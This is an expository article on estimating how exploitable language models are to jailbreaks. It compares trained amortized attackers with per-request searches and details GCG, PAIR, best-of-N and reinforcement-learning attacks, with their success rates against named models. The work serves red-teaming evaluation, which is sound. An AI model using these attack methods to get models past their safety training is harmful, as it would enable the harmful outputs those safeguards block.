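# Amortized attackers and per-request search in estimating how exploitable a language model is

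## What exploitability means and how attackers estimate it

Developers train large language models to refuse harmful requests, such as a request for help with a weapon or a fraud, but people regularly find inputs ("jailbreaks") that get a model to comply. Companies and outside researchers therefore attack models on purpose, a practice called red teaming, and software now does much of the attacking. One kind of software, the amortized attacker, is a model trained once and then run on any number of harmful requests. The other kind, per-request search, starts from scratch on each request and tries inputs until one works or it reaches a set limit. The amortized attacker needs far less compute per request. But it can miss attacks that a search would have found, so an evaluator who relies on it may report a model as safer than it is.

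### A schematic test

Suppose a developer has trained a chat model, the target model, to refuse every request for a soup recipe, and an evaluator wants to know how well the refusals hold up. The evaluator writes ten requests, each for a different soup, and the target refuses all ten unmodified requests. An attack changes a request before it reaches the target. In this example, the evaluator may append any suffix of up to 32 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), which defines the attack space. A judge, either a person or another model, marks each response 1 if it contains a usable recipe for the requested soup and 0 if it does not.

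Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) describe the same parts in general form in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. An attack is a transformation that turns a base prompt into a new prompt, and the judge is a function of both the response and the base prompt. The judge takes the base prompt as an input because an attack fails if the response, however good, answers a different request.

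The attacker now tries three suffixes per soup. The first suffix works on two of the ten soups, and at least one of the three works on five. The attack success rate with one attempt, ASR@1, is therefore 20%, and ASR@3 is 50%. ASR@k is the share of requests for which at least one of the first k attempts works, so it can't fall as k grows.

The chance of success can rise a lot with repeated attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, point out that a 1% chance per attempt becomes about 60% over 90 attempts. That calculation assumes every request is equally hard. If one request in a hundred always succeeds and the rest never do, ASR@1 is also 1%, but the success rate after 90 attempts is still 1%. In one experiment, Nguyen and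 colleagues sent 50 unaltered harmful requests, with no attack, to the open model Llama 2-7B 100 times each at an ordinary randomness setting. A judge model found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests, though the same judge had found none in the baseline run of the main benchmark.

The choice of judge can change the measured success rate even more. When the same researchers translated requests into languages with little training data, a judge that only looked for stock refusal phrases counted 144 successes out of 150, while a model that scored the content of the answers counted 4. On one target, 31 of the 50 responses they reviewed just translated the request back into English.

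Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that a success rate estimates some underlying quantity, and that comparing two rates makes sense only if the underlying quantities are comparable and the rates are valid measures of them. For an evaluator who wants to know how badly a target could fail, that quantity is the target's exploitability.

### Exploitability and the best response

Exploitability is a term from game theory. A rock-paper-scissors player who always plays rock breaks even on average against an opponent who picks at random, so the results of such matches would not reveal a weakness. But the player loses every round to an opponent who always plays paper. Always playing paper is the best response to always playing rock, meaning the strategy that does best against it. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart et al., 2020) starts from the standard definition for two-player games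 in which one side's gain is the other's loss. A player's shortfall is the result they could guarantee with perfect play minus the result their actual strategy gets against its best response. Exploitability is the average of this shortfall over both players. In rock-paper-scissors, perfect play guarantees 0 and always playing rock gets −1 against its best response, so the shortfall is 1.

Red teaming fits this framework quite well. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) describes it as a game in which an attacker proposes a prompt and a defender answers. The defender loses a point for an unsafe answer and nothing for a safe one. At equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its play, the defender answers every possible prompt safely. A perfect target therefore loses no points, and the exploitability of a real target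 is the success of the strongest attacker against it. *MAGIC* (2026) uses a sequential version, in which the defender moves after seeing the prompt. Both papers train the two sides together, whereas an evaluator holds the target fixed and optimizes only the attacker.

"Strongest attacker" always means strongest within a stated attack space. A target may withstand every 32-token suffix but fail against an attacker who can rewrite the whole conversation, in which case its exploitability differs between the two attack spaces.

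An exact calculation has to go through every line of play. Timbers and colleagues call this barely feasible for two-player limit Texas hold'em, which has about 10¹⁴ decision points, and hopeless for the no-limit version, which has about 10¹⁶⁰, or for Go, which has about 10¹⁷⁰. In the soup example, a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 10¹⁶⁰ possible suffixes of 32 tokens, about the same as the number of decision points in no-limit hold'em.

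Timbers and colleagues trained an exploiter to approximate the best response to a frozen opponent. Freezing the opponent's strategy turns the game into a one-player learning problem, which reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) can handle. At each decision, the exploiter samples the hidden cards that the opponent might hold, weighted by how the frozen opponent plays. It simulates many continuations, using a neural network to guide the search, and picks its move from the ones the search visited most. The network then learns from the search results and from who won. The exploiter's winnings after training are the estimate of exploitability.

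In toy games, where the exact exploitability is known, the neural-network version found 86% to 97% of it. The more instructive test used full-size two-player hold'em against three trivial bots whose exact exploitability is also known. It compared the exploiter with local best response, an older hand-built poker method that looks a short way ahead and assumes the opponent will call every bet.

| Frozen opponent | Exact value | Learned exploiter | Local best response |
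|---|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 1.50 | 1.50 (100%) | 1.50 (99.7%) |
| Always calls | 2.33 | 1.61 (69%) | 2.31 (99.1%) |
| Plays at random | 8.80 | 8.71 (98.9%) | 5.69 (64.6%) |

Values are in big blinds (the larger forced bet) per game. Against the bot that always calls, the hand-built method's assumption happens to be true, and the method easily beats the learned exploiter. Against random play, where winning the most takes several steps of planning, the learned exploiter does better. An evaluator with only one of these tools would have missed about a third of one bot's weakness and could not have detected this from that tool's winnings alone. Taking the better figure for each bot brings every estimate to within about 1% of the true value.

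Learning is still unattractive where exact calculation is possible. In Leduc poker, one of the toy games, calculating the exact best response takes 30 microseconds, while learning a response takes 150 seconds.

### Why the estimate is a lower bound

The strongest attacker in a space does at least as well as any other attacker in it, so the success of an evaluator's attacker is a lower bound on exploitability.

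Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, analyzed this problem for image classifiers, which tiny changes to an image can fool. The true risk is the average loss under the worst allowed change to each image. Researchers report the average loss under the changes their attack found, which underestimates the true risk. Uesato and colleagues call the difference the model's "obscurity" to that attack. Ordinary test error converges to the right value as the test set grows, but this bias remains because it comes from the attack. When they attacked published defenses with a different search method, one defense's accuracy fell from 75% in its original evaluation to 0%, and another's fell from 75% to below 10%.

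A successful attack thus proves a weakness, but a failed one may mean either that the space contains no working attack or that the attacker did not find it. Timbers and colleagues saw the second case in chess. Their exploiter learned to beat a chess agent from an early stage of its training, but not the same agent after twice as much training or more. They think the exploiter never won a first game and so had nothing to learn from. The agent was still beatable, since even at full strength it could not beat Stockfish, a standard chess program, above level 5.

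How exploitable a language model appears depends on the attacker. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tuned stronger attacks to each of 12 published defenses. Most of the defenses had reported attack success rates near zero, and most of the rates rose above 90%. Two of the defenses were against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in data that the model processes. Against these, a benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time and an adaptive search more than 95% of the time. Frontier models hold up much better than these research defenses, but their results also depend on the attacker. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 on 7,826 harmful requests. Fixed disguises of the request almost never worked, while the strongest adaptive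 search broke Opus 4.8 on 11.5% of requests, which is also a lower bound.

The bound holds only if the judge is right about the successes. In Go, Timbers and colleagues' exploiter beat a strong agent by steering it into positions that computer scoring counted as losses. Human players would have removed the dead stones and given the agent the win. Whether this counts as a weakness in the agent or a quirk of the scoring depends on how the judge should score the game. Making many attempts worsens the problem because each extra response is another chance for a false positive. Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand for this reason.

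Failed attacks don't prove that a model is secure, but they are some evidence of how much effort a successful attack would take. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, wrote that 6,000 failed attempts gave no guarantee against a more sophisticated attacker, though he granted that training against such attacks seems to make them much harder. If all 6,000 had been independent tries by one unchanging attacker, they would put that attacker's success rate below about 0.05% with 95% confidence. But this bound applies only to that attacker, and the evaluator wants to know about the strongest one.

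### Amortization and three levels of sharing

An amortized method spreads the computation done in training over many later cases, so that each new case takes little computation. The idea entered machine learning through probabilistic inference, which means working out hidden causes from observed data. Gershman and Goodman (2014), in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, observed that most inference algorithms are "memoryless", meaning that they repeat all the work when given the same query again. People do not seem to reason this way. Someone who has once made out the dalmatian in a well-known picture of black blotches sees it instantly from then on. Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman (2013), in *Learning Stochastic Inverses*, had already built algorithms that do computation upfront so that later queries are fast. *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013) did something similar, using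 a neural network to replace a slow iterative calculation for every data point.

*Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) extends this to optimization in general. Each context x defines a problem, which is to find the y that minimizes an objective f(y; x). A conventional solver starts from scratch on every x. An amortized method trains a model to predict y directly from x, for example by adjusting the model until its predictions give low values of f across many contexts. In one example, a trained network takes 0.4 milliseconds to solve a batch of 1,024 problems, while solving them from scratch to the same quality takes 8 seconds.

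For an attacker, x is the request, y is the attack, and f measures how far the target is from complying. The speed-up may not carry over without loss. Amos notes that amortized models work best when the solution changes predictably with the context and the contexts are not too varied, and most of the theory assumes that y is continuous. But a suffix is a string of discrete tokens, and two requests that differ by a word may need quite different suffixes. The amortization gap, a term from *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders* (2018), is the loss in success from using such a model instead of solving each case separately.

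What the training spreads its cost over can differ. Martin and Sandholm (2023), in *ApproxED*, train a best-response function that takes any opponent's strategy as input, so their sharing is across opponents. In red teaming the opponent stays fixed and the sharing is across requests. How much sharing there is remains a choice, and Paulus, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2024), in *AdvPrompter*, write the attacker's problem in three versions:

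- With a universal attack, the attacker looks for a single suffix that does well on all the requests at once. After that a new request costs nothing, but the suffix cannot adapt to what the request is about.
- With an amortized attacker, the attacker looks for a single set of model weights. The model reads the request and writes a suffix for it, which takes Paulus and colleagues' model a second or two.
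- With per-request search, each request gets an optimization of its own and nothing carries over. Paulus and colleagues put the cost of earlier methods of this kind at 20 minutes to several hours per suffix.

If every optimization were perfect, per-request search would do at least as well as a trained attacker model, which would do at least as well as a universal suffix. The search could always pick whatever the model would have written, and the model could always write the universal suffix. Real optimizers stop early, so a short search on one request can do worse than a model that has learned from hundreds of others. The trained model, or amortized attacker, can therefore score higher even if sharing one model across requests limits how strong its attacks can be.

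In the soup kitchen example, suppose the best universal suffix gets 3 of the 10 recipes, a trained attacker gets 6, and a long separate search on each soup gets 8. An evaluator who has only the trained attacker measures a 60% success rate. They then have to ask how many recipes they miss by using one attacker for every soup, and when that number is large enough to matter for the decision at hand.

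## Defining the quantity and the gap

In the soup example, the trained attacker got 6 of the 10 recipes and the separate searches got 8. That difference depends on the two particular programs used. A better search might have found all 10, and a better-trained attacker might have matched it. To isolate the loss from sharing one attacker, the evaluator has to compare both methods with a quantity that depends on the target and not on the attack software.

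### The ceiling on a shared attacker

Let R(x, a) be the probability that attack a succeeds on request x. Language models pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal once and a harmful answer the next time. The evaluator keeps the target model, its randomness setting and the judge fixed, since R depends on all of them. In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) estimated such probabilities by generating 100 random variations of a harmful prompt, sampling 300 responses to each, and taking the share that a judge model marked as unsafe.

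A trained attacker is a policy π. After reading request x, it outputs attack a with probability π(a | x), so its chance of success on that request is

r(x) = Σₐ π(a | x) R(x, a).

The most that any attacker could get on x in one attempt is maxₐ R(x, a), the largest value of R for any attack in the space. There are finitely many suffixes of up to 32 tokens, so this maximum exists even if nobody can find it. Its average over the requests is the per-request optimum, which is the target's exploitability within the attack space for a single attempt. No shared policy can beat it:

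1. The probabilities π(a | x) add up to 1, so r(x) is a weighted average of the values R(x, a).
2. A weighted average can't exceed the largest value that goes into it, so r(x) ≤ maxₐ R(x, a) on every request.
3. Averaging both sides over the requests preserves the inequality, so the average of r(x) is at most the average of maxₐ R(x, a).

The argument works for any policy, so it also works for the best one.

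The two sides are equal exactly when, on every request, the policy puts all its probability on attacks that have the highest R. This is easy when one attack is best for every request, since a universal suffix is then enough. Otherwise the policy has to identify a best attack from the text of each request, without ever making a mistake.

*Amortized Inference Regularization* (Shu, Bui and colleagues, 2018) makes the same comparison for models of images. The two formulas differ only in where the maximum is taken. The per-case optimum takes the maximum for each case and then averages the results. The amortized version chooses one rule for all cases to maximize the average, so its value is always equal to or lower than the per-case optimum.

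### Three requests and three attack styles

Suppose there are three requests and three styles of attack, and each request has one matching style. The matching style succeeds with probability 0.9 on the first request, 0.8 on the second and 0.7 on the third. Any other style succeeds with probability 0.1.

The per-request optimum is (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7) / 3 = 0.80. An attacker who must use one style for all three requests does best with the first style, which averages (0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1) / 3 = 0.37. A trained attacker that picks the matching style 70% of the time and each wrong style 15% of the time succeeds on the first request with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. The same calculation gives 0.59 on the second request and 0.52 on the third. The trained attacker's average is therefore 0.59, which is 0.21 below the optimum.

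Most evaluators allow more than one attempt. Biroli gives a formula for an attacker who draws N attacks independently and samples M responses to each. The chance of at least one success on request x is

1 − [averageₐ (1 − R(x, a))ᴹ]ᴺ,

and the success rate is the average of this over the requests. For five fresh attacks with one response each, N is 5 and M is 1.

| Policy | One attempt | Five attempts |
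|---|---|---|
| Matching style every time | 0.80 | 0.999 |
| Matching style 70% of the time | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| First style every time | 0.37 | 0.61 |
| Random style every time | 0.33 | 0.87 |

With five attempts, the trained attacker's shortfall drops from 0.21 to about 0.01, because five draws almost never all land on a wrong style. The attacker stuck on the first style gains little from the extra attempts on the second and third requests, where each attempt has a 0.1 chance of success and at least one of the five succeeds only 41% of the time. An amortization gap is therefore hard to interpret unless the evaluator states the number of attempts.

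The last two rows show that picking a style at random is slightly worse than always using the first style when there is one attempt, but much better when there are five. An attacker trained only for single-attempt success can therefore be unsuitable for measuring ASR@5, particularly since training tends to narrow the variety of its attacks.

The result also depends on what the evaluator repeats. If the 70% attacker draws one style and samples five responses to it (N = 1, M = 5), it reaches only 0.82, because a wrong style stays wrong for all five. With five fresh draws and one response to each, it reaches 0.99. Fresh draws never do worse for the same number of responses, although Biroli finds that sampling several responses per attack can still be the better use of compute. The formula covers only independent draws, not a search that uses each failure to choose its next attempt.

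### Five sources of shortfall

The 70% attacker could fall short for several reasons, which have different remedies. Adding some details to the example separates them. Another attack outside the three allowed styles, say a long conversation, would succeed 90% of the time on every request. The attacker's network is too small to recognize the matching style more than 90% of the time. On three new requests with the same success chances as the old ones, the trained attacker picks the matching style only half the time. The evaluator runs it ten times on each new request and counts 12 successes in 30 attempts.

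| Attacker | Average success | Loss | Source of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best attack of any kind for each request | 0.90 | | |
| Best allowed style for each request | 0.80 | 0.10 | Limited attack space |
| Best policy the network can represent | 0.73 | 0.07 | Amortization gap |
| Policy that training produced | 0.59 | 0.14 | Imperfect training |
| Same policy on held-out requests | 0.45 | 0.14 | Generalization gap |
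| Rate observed in 30 attempts | 0.40 | 0.05 | Too few samples |

The losses add up to 0.50, which is the full gap between what a determined attacker could do and what the evaluator reports. Only the 0.07 in the third row comes from sharing one network of this size, and a larger network might remove it. Longer training would help with the loss in the fourth row, and more varied training requests would help with the loss in the fifth.

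Real experiments rarely separate the amortization gap from imperfect training, because nobody knows the best policy that a network could represent. One clue is whether the loss shrinks with more training. *CogFormer* (2026) describes a network that estimates the parameters of a whole family of statistical models, where earlier networks handled one model each. With the same amount of simulated training data, its errors were within about 15% of the specialized network's, and it related the parameters to one another in detectably different ways. More training data reduced these differences, so at least part of the loss came from imperfect training.

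The training objective can also differ from R. Paulus and colleagues, for example, train their attacker with a loss that is lower for suffixes that make a compliant reply likely and read like ordinary text. The suffix with the lowest loss need not have the highest chance of success, so an attacker could minimize this loss perfectly and still fall short of the ceiling.

The generalization gap is easy to misread when the held-out requests are harder or easier than the training requests. In the table they are equally hard, so the whole drop from 0.59 to 0.45 is due to imperfect generalization. In general, the evaluator has to compare the shortfall from the per-request optimum on each set. *Generalization Gap in Amortized Inference* (2022) applies this idea to a model of handwritten digits. With the trained inference network, the model seemed to overfit badly. When the researchers replaced the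 network's answers on the test images with the best answer for each image, the test score hardly worsened during training. Most of the overfitting was therefore in the inference network.

Unlike the other losses, sampling error can raise the estimate as well as lower it. With 30 attempts and a true rate of 0.45, the standard deviation is about 9 percentage points, so the evaluator could just as easily have seen 0.50. The choice of requests adds more noise, since requests differ in difficulty. In Biroli's fit for the chat model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a request one standard deviation easier than another has about 6.6 times the chance of success per attempt. For a base model without safety training, the factor is about 1.4.

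Picking the best attack by its test score and then reporting that same score turns sampling error into a consistent overestimate. Suppose a search tries 20 attacks on a request, once each, and each has a true success chance of 10%. There is an 88% chance that at least one succeeds, and an evaluator who then reports a 100% success rate for that attack greatly overestimates R. Scoring the chosen attack on fresh responses removes this bias. ASR@20 doesn't have the bias because it requires only one success.

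### When the search scores lower

The per-request optimum is a mathematical ceiling, and a real search usually stops below it. The observed difference between the two methods is therefore a difference between two shortfalls:

search's success − trained attacker's success = trained attacker's shortfall − search's shortfall.

Suppose a short search in the three-style example finds the matching style only half the time. It scores 0.45, which is 0.35 below the optimum, while the trained attacker scores 0.59, which is 0.21 below. Subtracting the trained attacker's score from the search's gives −0.14. An evaluator who read this difference as the amortization gap would conclude that a shared attacker does better than the best attack for each request, which the proof rules out.

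Per-request searches can greatly underestimate how exploitable a model is. In *Black-box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions* (2025), one such search succeeded on 56% of requests against GPT-4.1 mini and another succeeded on 98%. One cause is the search's objective. Many searches look for a suffix that makes the target's reply begin with a set phrase of agreement, which is a convenient stand-in for compliance. In the *TROPT* (2026) experiments, replacing that phrase with the response of a version of the target that had already lost its safeguards raised the suffixes' median success across requests by more than half. The starting point also matters. Starting from a hand-written jailbreak more than doubled the median, but results then varied much more from run to run.

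A trained model can avoid some of these failures, as Amos notes, by using information from other problems. *Amortized Set Prediction for Inverse IFS Reconstruction from Density Maps* (2026) gives an example from outside language models, the task of recovering the rules that generate a fractal from a picture of it. A search that started from a trained network's prediction beat one from a random start, even when the random-start search had twice the budget. On an outside benchmark, the combined method matched the average accuracy of a leading per-image optimizer and failed less often, although the optimizer found a closer fit on most images. Averages can hide this kind of pattern in red teaming too. Paulus and colleagues' trained attacker outscored one of the per-request searches on one target, but that result alone doesn't show which requests each method won.

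A positive difference shows that the trained attacker falls short of the optimum by at least that much, leaving aside sampling error and mistakes by the judge. If the search scores 8 out of 10 and the trained attacker 6, the optimum is at least 8, so the shortfall is at least 2. A difference of zero or below doesn't limit how large the shortfall could be, because both methods may be missing the same attacks. In either case, the evaluator can keep the better of the two attacks on each request, as with the poker bots earlier, and get a lower bound on the optimum at least as high as either method gives alone.

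### The amortization gap in variational autoencoders

Researchers have measured amortization gaps most carefully in variational autoencoders, models that learn to generate images from a short list of hidden numbers. For each image, an encoder network outputs a probability distribution over the hidden numbers that might have produced it. The evidence lower bound, L, scores this distribution q. It can't exceed log p(x), the log-probability that the model gives to image x, and it reaches that value only if the encoder's distribution is exactly right. Write q* for the best allowed distribution for one image. The encoder's total loss then splits in two:

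log p(x) − L[q] = (log p(x) − L[q*]) + (L[q*] − L[q]).

The first bracket is the approximation gap, which comes from allowing only simple distributions and corresponds to a limited attack space. The second is the amortization gap, but its measured value also includes the effect of imperfect training, because q comes from an actual trained encoder.

In *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, Cremer, Li and Duvenaud estimated both. They optimized a separate distribution for each image, starting from a standard point rather than the encoder's output, until the score stopped improving. They used 1,000 training images from each of two simpler datasets and 100 from a harder one. The results are in nats, the units of natural logarithms, and a difference of one nat is a factor of about 2.7 in probability.

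| Images | Total gap | Amortization gap | Share of total | Amortization gap, larger encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 2.77 | 1.34 | 48% | 1.11 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 7.28 | 4.22 | 58% | 3.09 |
| 3-bit CIFAR (simplified color photos) | 52.22 | 37.47 | 72% | – |

The amortization gap grew with the difficulty of the images, both in nats and as a share of the total. Widening the encoder's layers from 200 to 500 units reduced the gap by 17% for the images of digits and 27% for those of clothing.

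These figures are weak evidence about the size of the gap in red teaming. The units differ, and the image generator trains alongside the encoder and can adapt to the distributions it produces, whereas a target model under test stays fixed. In an experiment closer to red teaming, Cremer and colleagues froze a trained generator and fitted new encoders to it. An encoder with no hidden layers had an amortization gap of 43.22 nats and an approximation gap of only 1.91 nats. When they let it output more flexible distributions, which added trainable parameters, the amortization gap fell to about 13 nats. The change was meant to widen the range of distributions available, but most of the improvement came from making the encoder more capable.

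The larger encoder overfitted its training images and did clearly worse on held-out ones than a standard encoder with more flexible outputs. Shu and colleagues therefore restricted the encoder, for example by adding noise to its input during training. This reduced the total gap on held-out digits from 8.54 to 6.34 nats and also helped on a set of silhouettes, but the gap rose slightly on a collection of handwritten characters. An evaluator who enlarges an attacker's network to close the amortization gap may likewise widen the generalization gap.

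Other researchers have changed how the network handles its input. *Instance-Adaptive Parametrization for Amortized Variational Inference* (2026) adds a second network that adjusts the encoder's weights for each image, which narrows the gap without a separate optimization. *Three Costs of Amortizing Gaussian Process Inference with Neural Processes* (2026) analyzes networks that summarize a set of n data points by averaging their features. Averaging discards information about how the features vary together, which causes an amortization gap that shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Keeping that information makes the gap shrink at least as fast as 1/n², but amortization also causes another error that stays constant however large n is.

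Some gaps remain however large the network is. *Amortized Variational Inference* (Margossian and Blei, 2023) shows that closing the gap requires a function that maps each observation to its best answer, a condition much like the equality condition above. No such function exists if two cases give the network the same input but have different best answers. In an experiment on a simulated time series, the best answer at each step depended on the current and previous observations. A network that received only the current one fell short even with 20 units per layer, while a network that received both closed the gap with 4. Giving the network more input does not always close the gap. In a hidden Markov model, where each hidden state depends on the one before, every observation affects every hidden state differently. Margossian and Blei prove that for some of these models, no shared function of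 part of the data gives the best answer at every step.

Red teaming meets this condition as long as the target, its settings and the judge stay fixed. The best attack then depends only on the request, which the attacker can read, so a perfect policy exists in principle. This no longer holds if the evaluator also varies something the attacker can't see, such as the system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to the model). Suppose there is one request, and three equally likely hidden system prompts determine which style works, with the same success chances as before. Choosing the best style for each prompt still succeeds with an average probability of 0.80, but no attacker of any size can average more than 0.37 with one attempt.

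Margossian and Blei suggest an informal way to check whether a trained network has left a gap, which is to run a few steps of separate optimization on each case after training and see whether the answers improve. In *Iterative Amortized Inference*, Marino, Yue and Mandt (2018) plot an example of such a gap for one handwritten digit. The encoder gets close to the best answer in a single pass. Step-by-step optimization takes many iterations and is sensitive to the step size, but it ends closer. The equivalent check for an amortized attacker is a short search that starts from the suffixes it generates.

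If the search finds better attacks than the attacker produced, the attacker fell short, though this may be because its training got stuck rather than because the network is too small. If the search finds none, that is weaker evidence that there is no gap. Margossian and Blei warn that on hard problems many iterations may pass before any improvement appears, so a short run can miss a real gap. This is especially likely with suffixes, because a better one may differ in several tokens, and changing any one of them alone may not help.

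## Running a separate search on each request

An evaluator who uses a per-request search as a reference needs to know which attacks the search could have tried and whether a larger budget would still have helped. Both depend on how the search works.

### The common loop

Nasr and colleagues describe most automated attacks as a loop of four steps. The program proposes candidate attacks, scores each one by how the target reacts, selects the most promising, and updates whatever generates the next candidates. It repeats this until an attack works or the budget runs out. For a request for a leek soup recipe, the program might propose 500 suffixes, measure how likely the target is to begin a recipe after each one, keep the best, and make each of the next 500 by changing one token of it.

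The evaluator's access to the target limits which scores are available. With white-box access, the search can read the target's weights and compute gradients, which tell it how a small change to the input would change the output. With less access, it may see only the probabilities of the output tokens, or only the text of the responses. Four common kinds of search differ mainly in their access and in what guides them:

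| Search | Access needed | What guides it | Typical queries per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) | Weights and gradients | Probability of a set opening phrase | 256,000 |
| Refinement by a language model (PAIR) | Text of responses | A judge's verdict on each past attempt | Up to 90 |
| Best-of-N sampling | Text of responses | Nothing (the judge only decides when to stop) | Up to 10,000 |
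| Reinforcement learning | Text, and token probabilities for some scores | A score designed for the defense | 160 or more |

### Greedy coordinate gradient search

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced GCG. For each request they write an opening that agrees to it, such as "Sure, here is a recipe for leek soup". The search then looks for the suffix that minimizes

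L = −log p(opening | request + suffix).

A 20-token suffix and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allow 640,000 single-token changes, too many to test at every step. GCG uses the gradient to narrow them down:

1. It computes the gradient of L for every position in the suffix, which gives a rough estimate of how each possible replacement would change the loss.
2. At each of the 20 positions, it keeps the 256 replacements with the best estimates.
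3. It picks 512 of these 5,120 changes at random and runs the target on each to get the exact loss.
4. It makes the change with the lowest loss and goes back to the first step, 500 times in all.

That makes 256,000 evaluations for one request, which take nearly two hours on an A100, a data-center GPU. An older method, AutoPrompt, is almost identical to GCG but picks a single position in advance at each step. With the same number of evaluations, AutoPrompt got the model Vicuna-7B to produce an exact harmful string in 25% of cases, compared with 88% for GCG.

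GCG changes one token at a time, so it can get stuck when a better suffix differs in several tokens. It also stops after 500 steps whether or not it has succeeded. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, a model with stronger safety training, separate searches on 100 requests succeeded on 56% of them. When Zou and colleagues optimized a single suffix over 25 requests, it worked on 88% of those and on 84% of 100 held-out requests. Every separate search could have found that same suffix, so unless the held-out requests were much easier, many of the separate searches must have stopped far short of the optimum. The shared run did use more computation, however, because it scored each change on up to 25 requests.

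On Vicuna-7B, the separate searches succeeded on 99% of requests, and the shared suffix succeeded on 98% of held-out requests. The same algorithm and settings can therefore be a good reference for one target model and a poor one for another.

### Refinement by a prompted language model

PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), introduced in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023), needs only the target's responses. It instructs a second language model, the attacker, to get a particular harmful answer out of the target. The attacker writes a prompt, the target responds, and a judge decides whether the attempt succeeded. If it failed, the prompt, response and verdict are added to the attacker's conversation, and the attacker writes another prompt along with an assessment of whether its attempts are improving. The attacker's weights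 never change, so everything it learns about the target is in the conversation, which starts empty for each new request.

PAIR can rewrite the whole prompt, while GCG leaves the request intact and only adds a suffix, so the two methods search different attack spaces. An evaluator who wants to know what a trained suffix generator misses therefore can't simply use PAIR's success rate as an upper bound.

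Chao and colleagues' method, PAIR, runs 30 separate conversations of at most three rounds each. They chose many short conversations because most successes came on the first or second attempt, and beyond 50 rounds the success rate fell because the attacker got stuck in a loop. PAIR broke Vicuna-13B on 88% of 100 requests, averaging 10 queries per success, but it broke Llama-2 on only 4% and Claude 2 on none. Some failures may be due to the attacker model. With GPT-3.5 as the attacker, the success rate on Vicuna dropped to 69%, which they attribute partly to GPT-3.5's safety training.

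They also ran GCG with its usual settings, and it succeeded on 2% of requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, compared with 56% in Zou and colleagues' test. The two teams used different requests and judges, so a published success rate is a poor substitute for running the search again on the evaluator's own requests.

### Best-of-N sampling

Best-of-N makes random changes to a request, such as scrambled letters and odd capitalization, and sends each version once, without using earlier responses to choose the next change. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) stop at the first harmful response or after 10,000 attempts. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model at the time, this succeeded on 41% of 159 requests within 100 attempts and on 78% within 10,000. Sending a single unaltered request succeeded 0.6% of the time. Successful prompts worked only about 20% of the time when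 sent again, so best-of-N often succeeds by chance with a prompt that usually fails.

Best-of-N doesn't use failed attempts to improve later ones. If each attempt at a request has a one-in-a-million chance of success, 10,000 attempts will succeed only 1% of the time. Improving the candidate prompts can then help more than adding attempts. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, combining best-of-N with an attack that fills the prompt with examples cut the attempts needed for 74% success from 6,000 to 274.

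Independent attempts make success at a large budget easier to forecast. Hughes and colleagues fitted the curve −log(ASR@N) = aN⁻ᵇ to the first 1,000 attempts and predicted the success rate at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points for text. The forecasts were consistently too low for the most vulnerable models. Biroli offers a possible reason. In his model, the exponent grows slowly with the number of attempts because requests differ in difficulty, so a curve with a fixed exponent underestimates success at large budgets. His model, fitted to at most 100 variations per request, predicted the results at 10,000.

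### How close best-of-N gets to an optimal attacker

*LIAR* (2024) applies best-of-N to suffixes that an ordinary language model writes, with no extra training. In the later version of the paper, Beetham, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaks as Inference-Time Alignment*, prove a bound on how far this falls short of an optimal attacker. Let ρ₀ be the distribution of suffixes that the language model writes for a request, and ρ* the distribution that an optimal attacker would use. Then

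gap ≤ KL(ρ*, ρ₀) / (N − 1).

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much ρ* differs from what the model normally writes. If the best attacks look nothing like the model's usual output, KL is large and the bound requires many samples. KL is infinite if the model could never write those attacks, and the bound then gives no guarantee.

This gap is measured in log F, where F is the share of the model's own suffixes that do no better than a given suffix, so it can be small even when success rates differ greatly. Suppose one suffix in a million works and all the others fail. An attacker that uses only the working suffixes has a KL of ln(1,000,000) ≈ 13.8, so with N = 100 the gap is at most 13.8 / 99 ≈ 0.14. Yet that attacker always succeeds, while 100 samples include a working suffix only 0.01% of the time. The bound still holds because a failing suffix has F = 0.999999, whose logarithm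 is almost the 0 that a working suffix gets.

The bound shows that best-of-N comes close to the best of what the language model tends to write, but that may be far from the target's exploitability. Beetham and colleagues caution that their guarantees may not hold in real settings.

### Reinforcement learning

Unlike PAIR, reinforcement learning changes the attacker's weights. In Nasr and colleagues' version, each session has five rounds in which the attacker sends a candidate, sees the response and a score, and revises the candidate. The session's result is the best of the five scores. The attacker runs 32 sessions per sample (one request or one injection task), and a training algorithm then adjusts the attacker's weights to favor what scored well.

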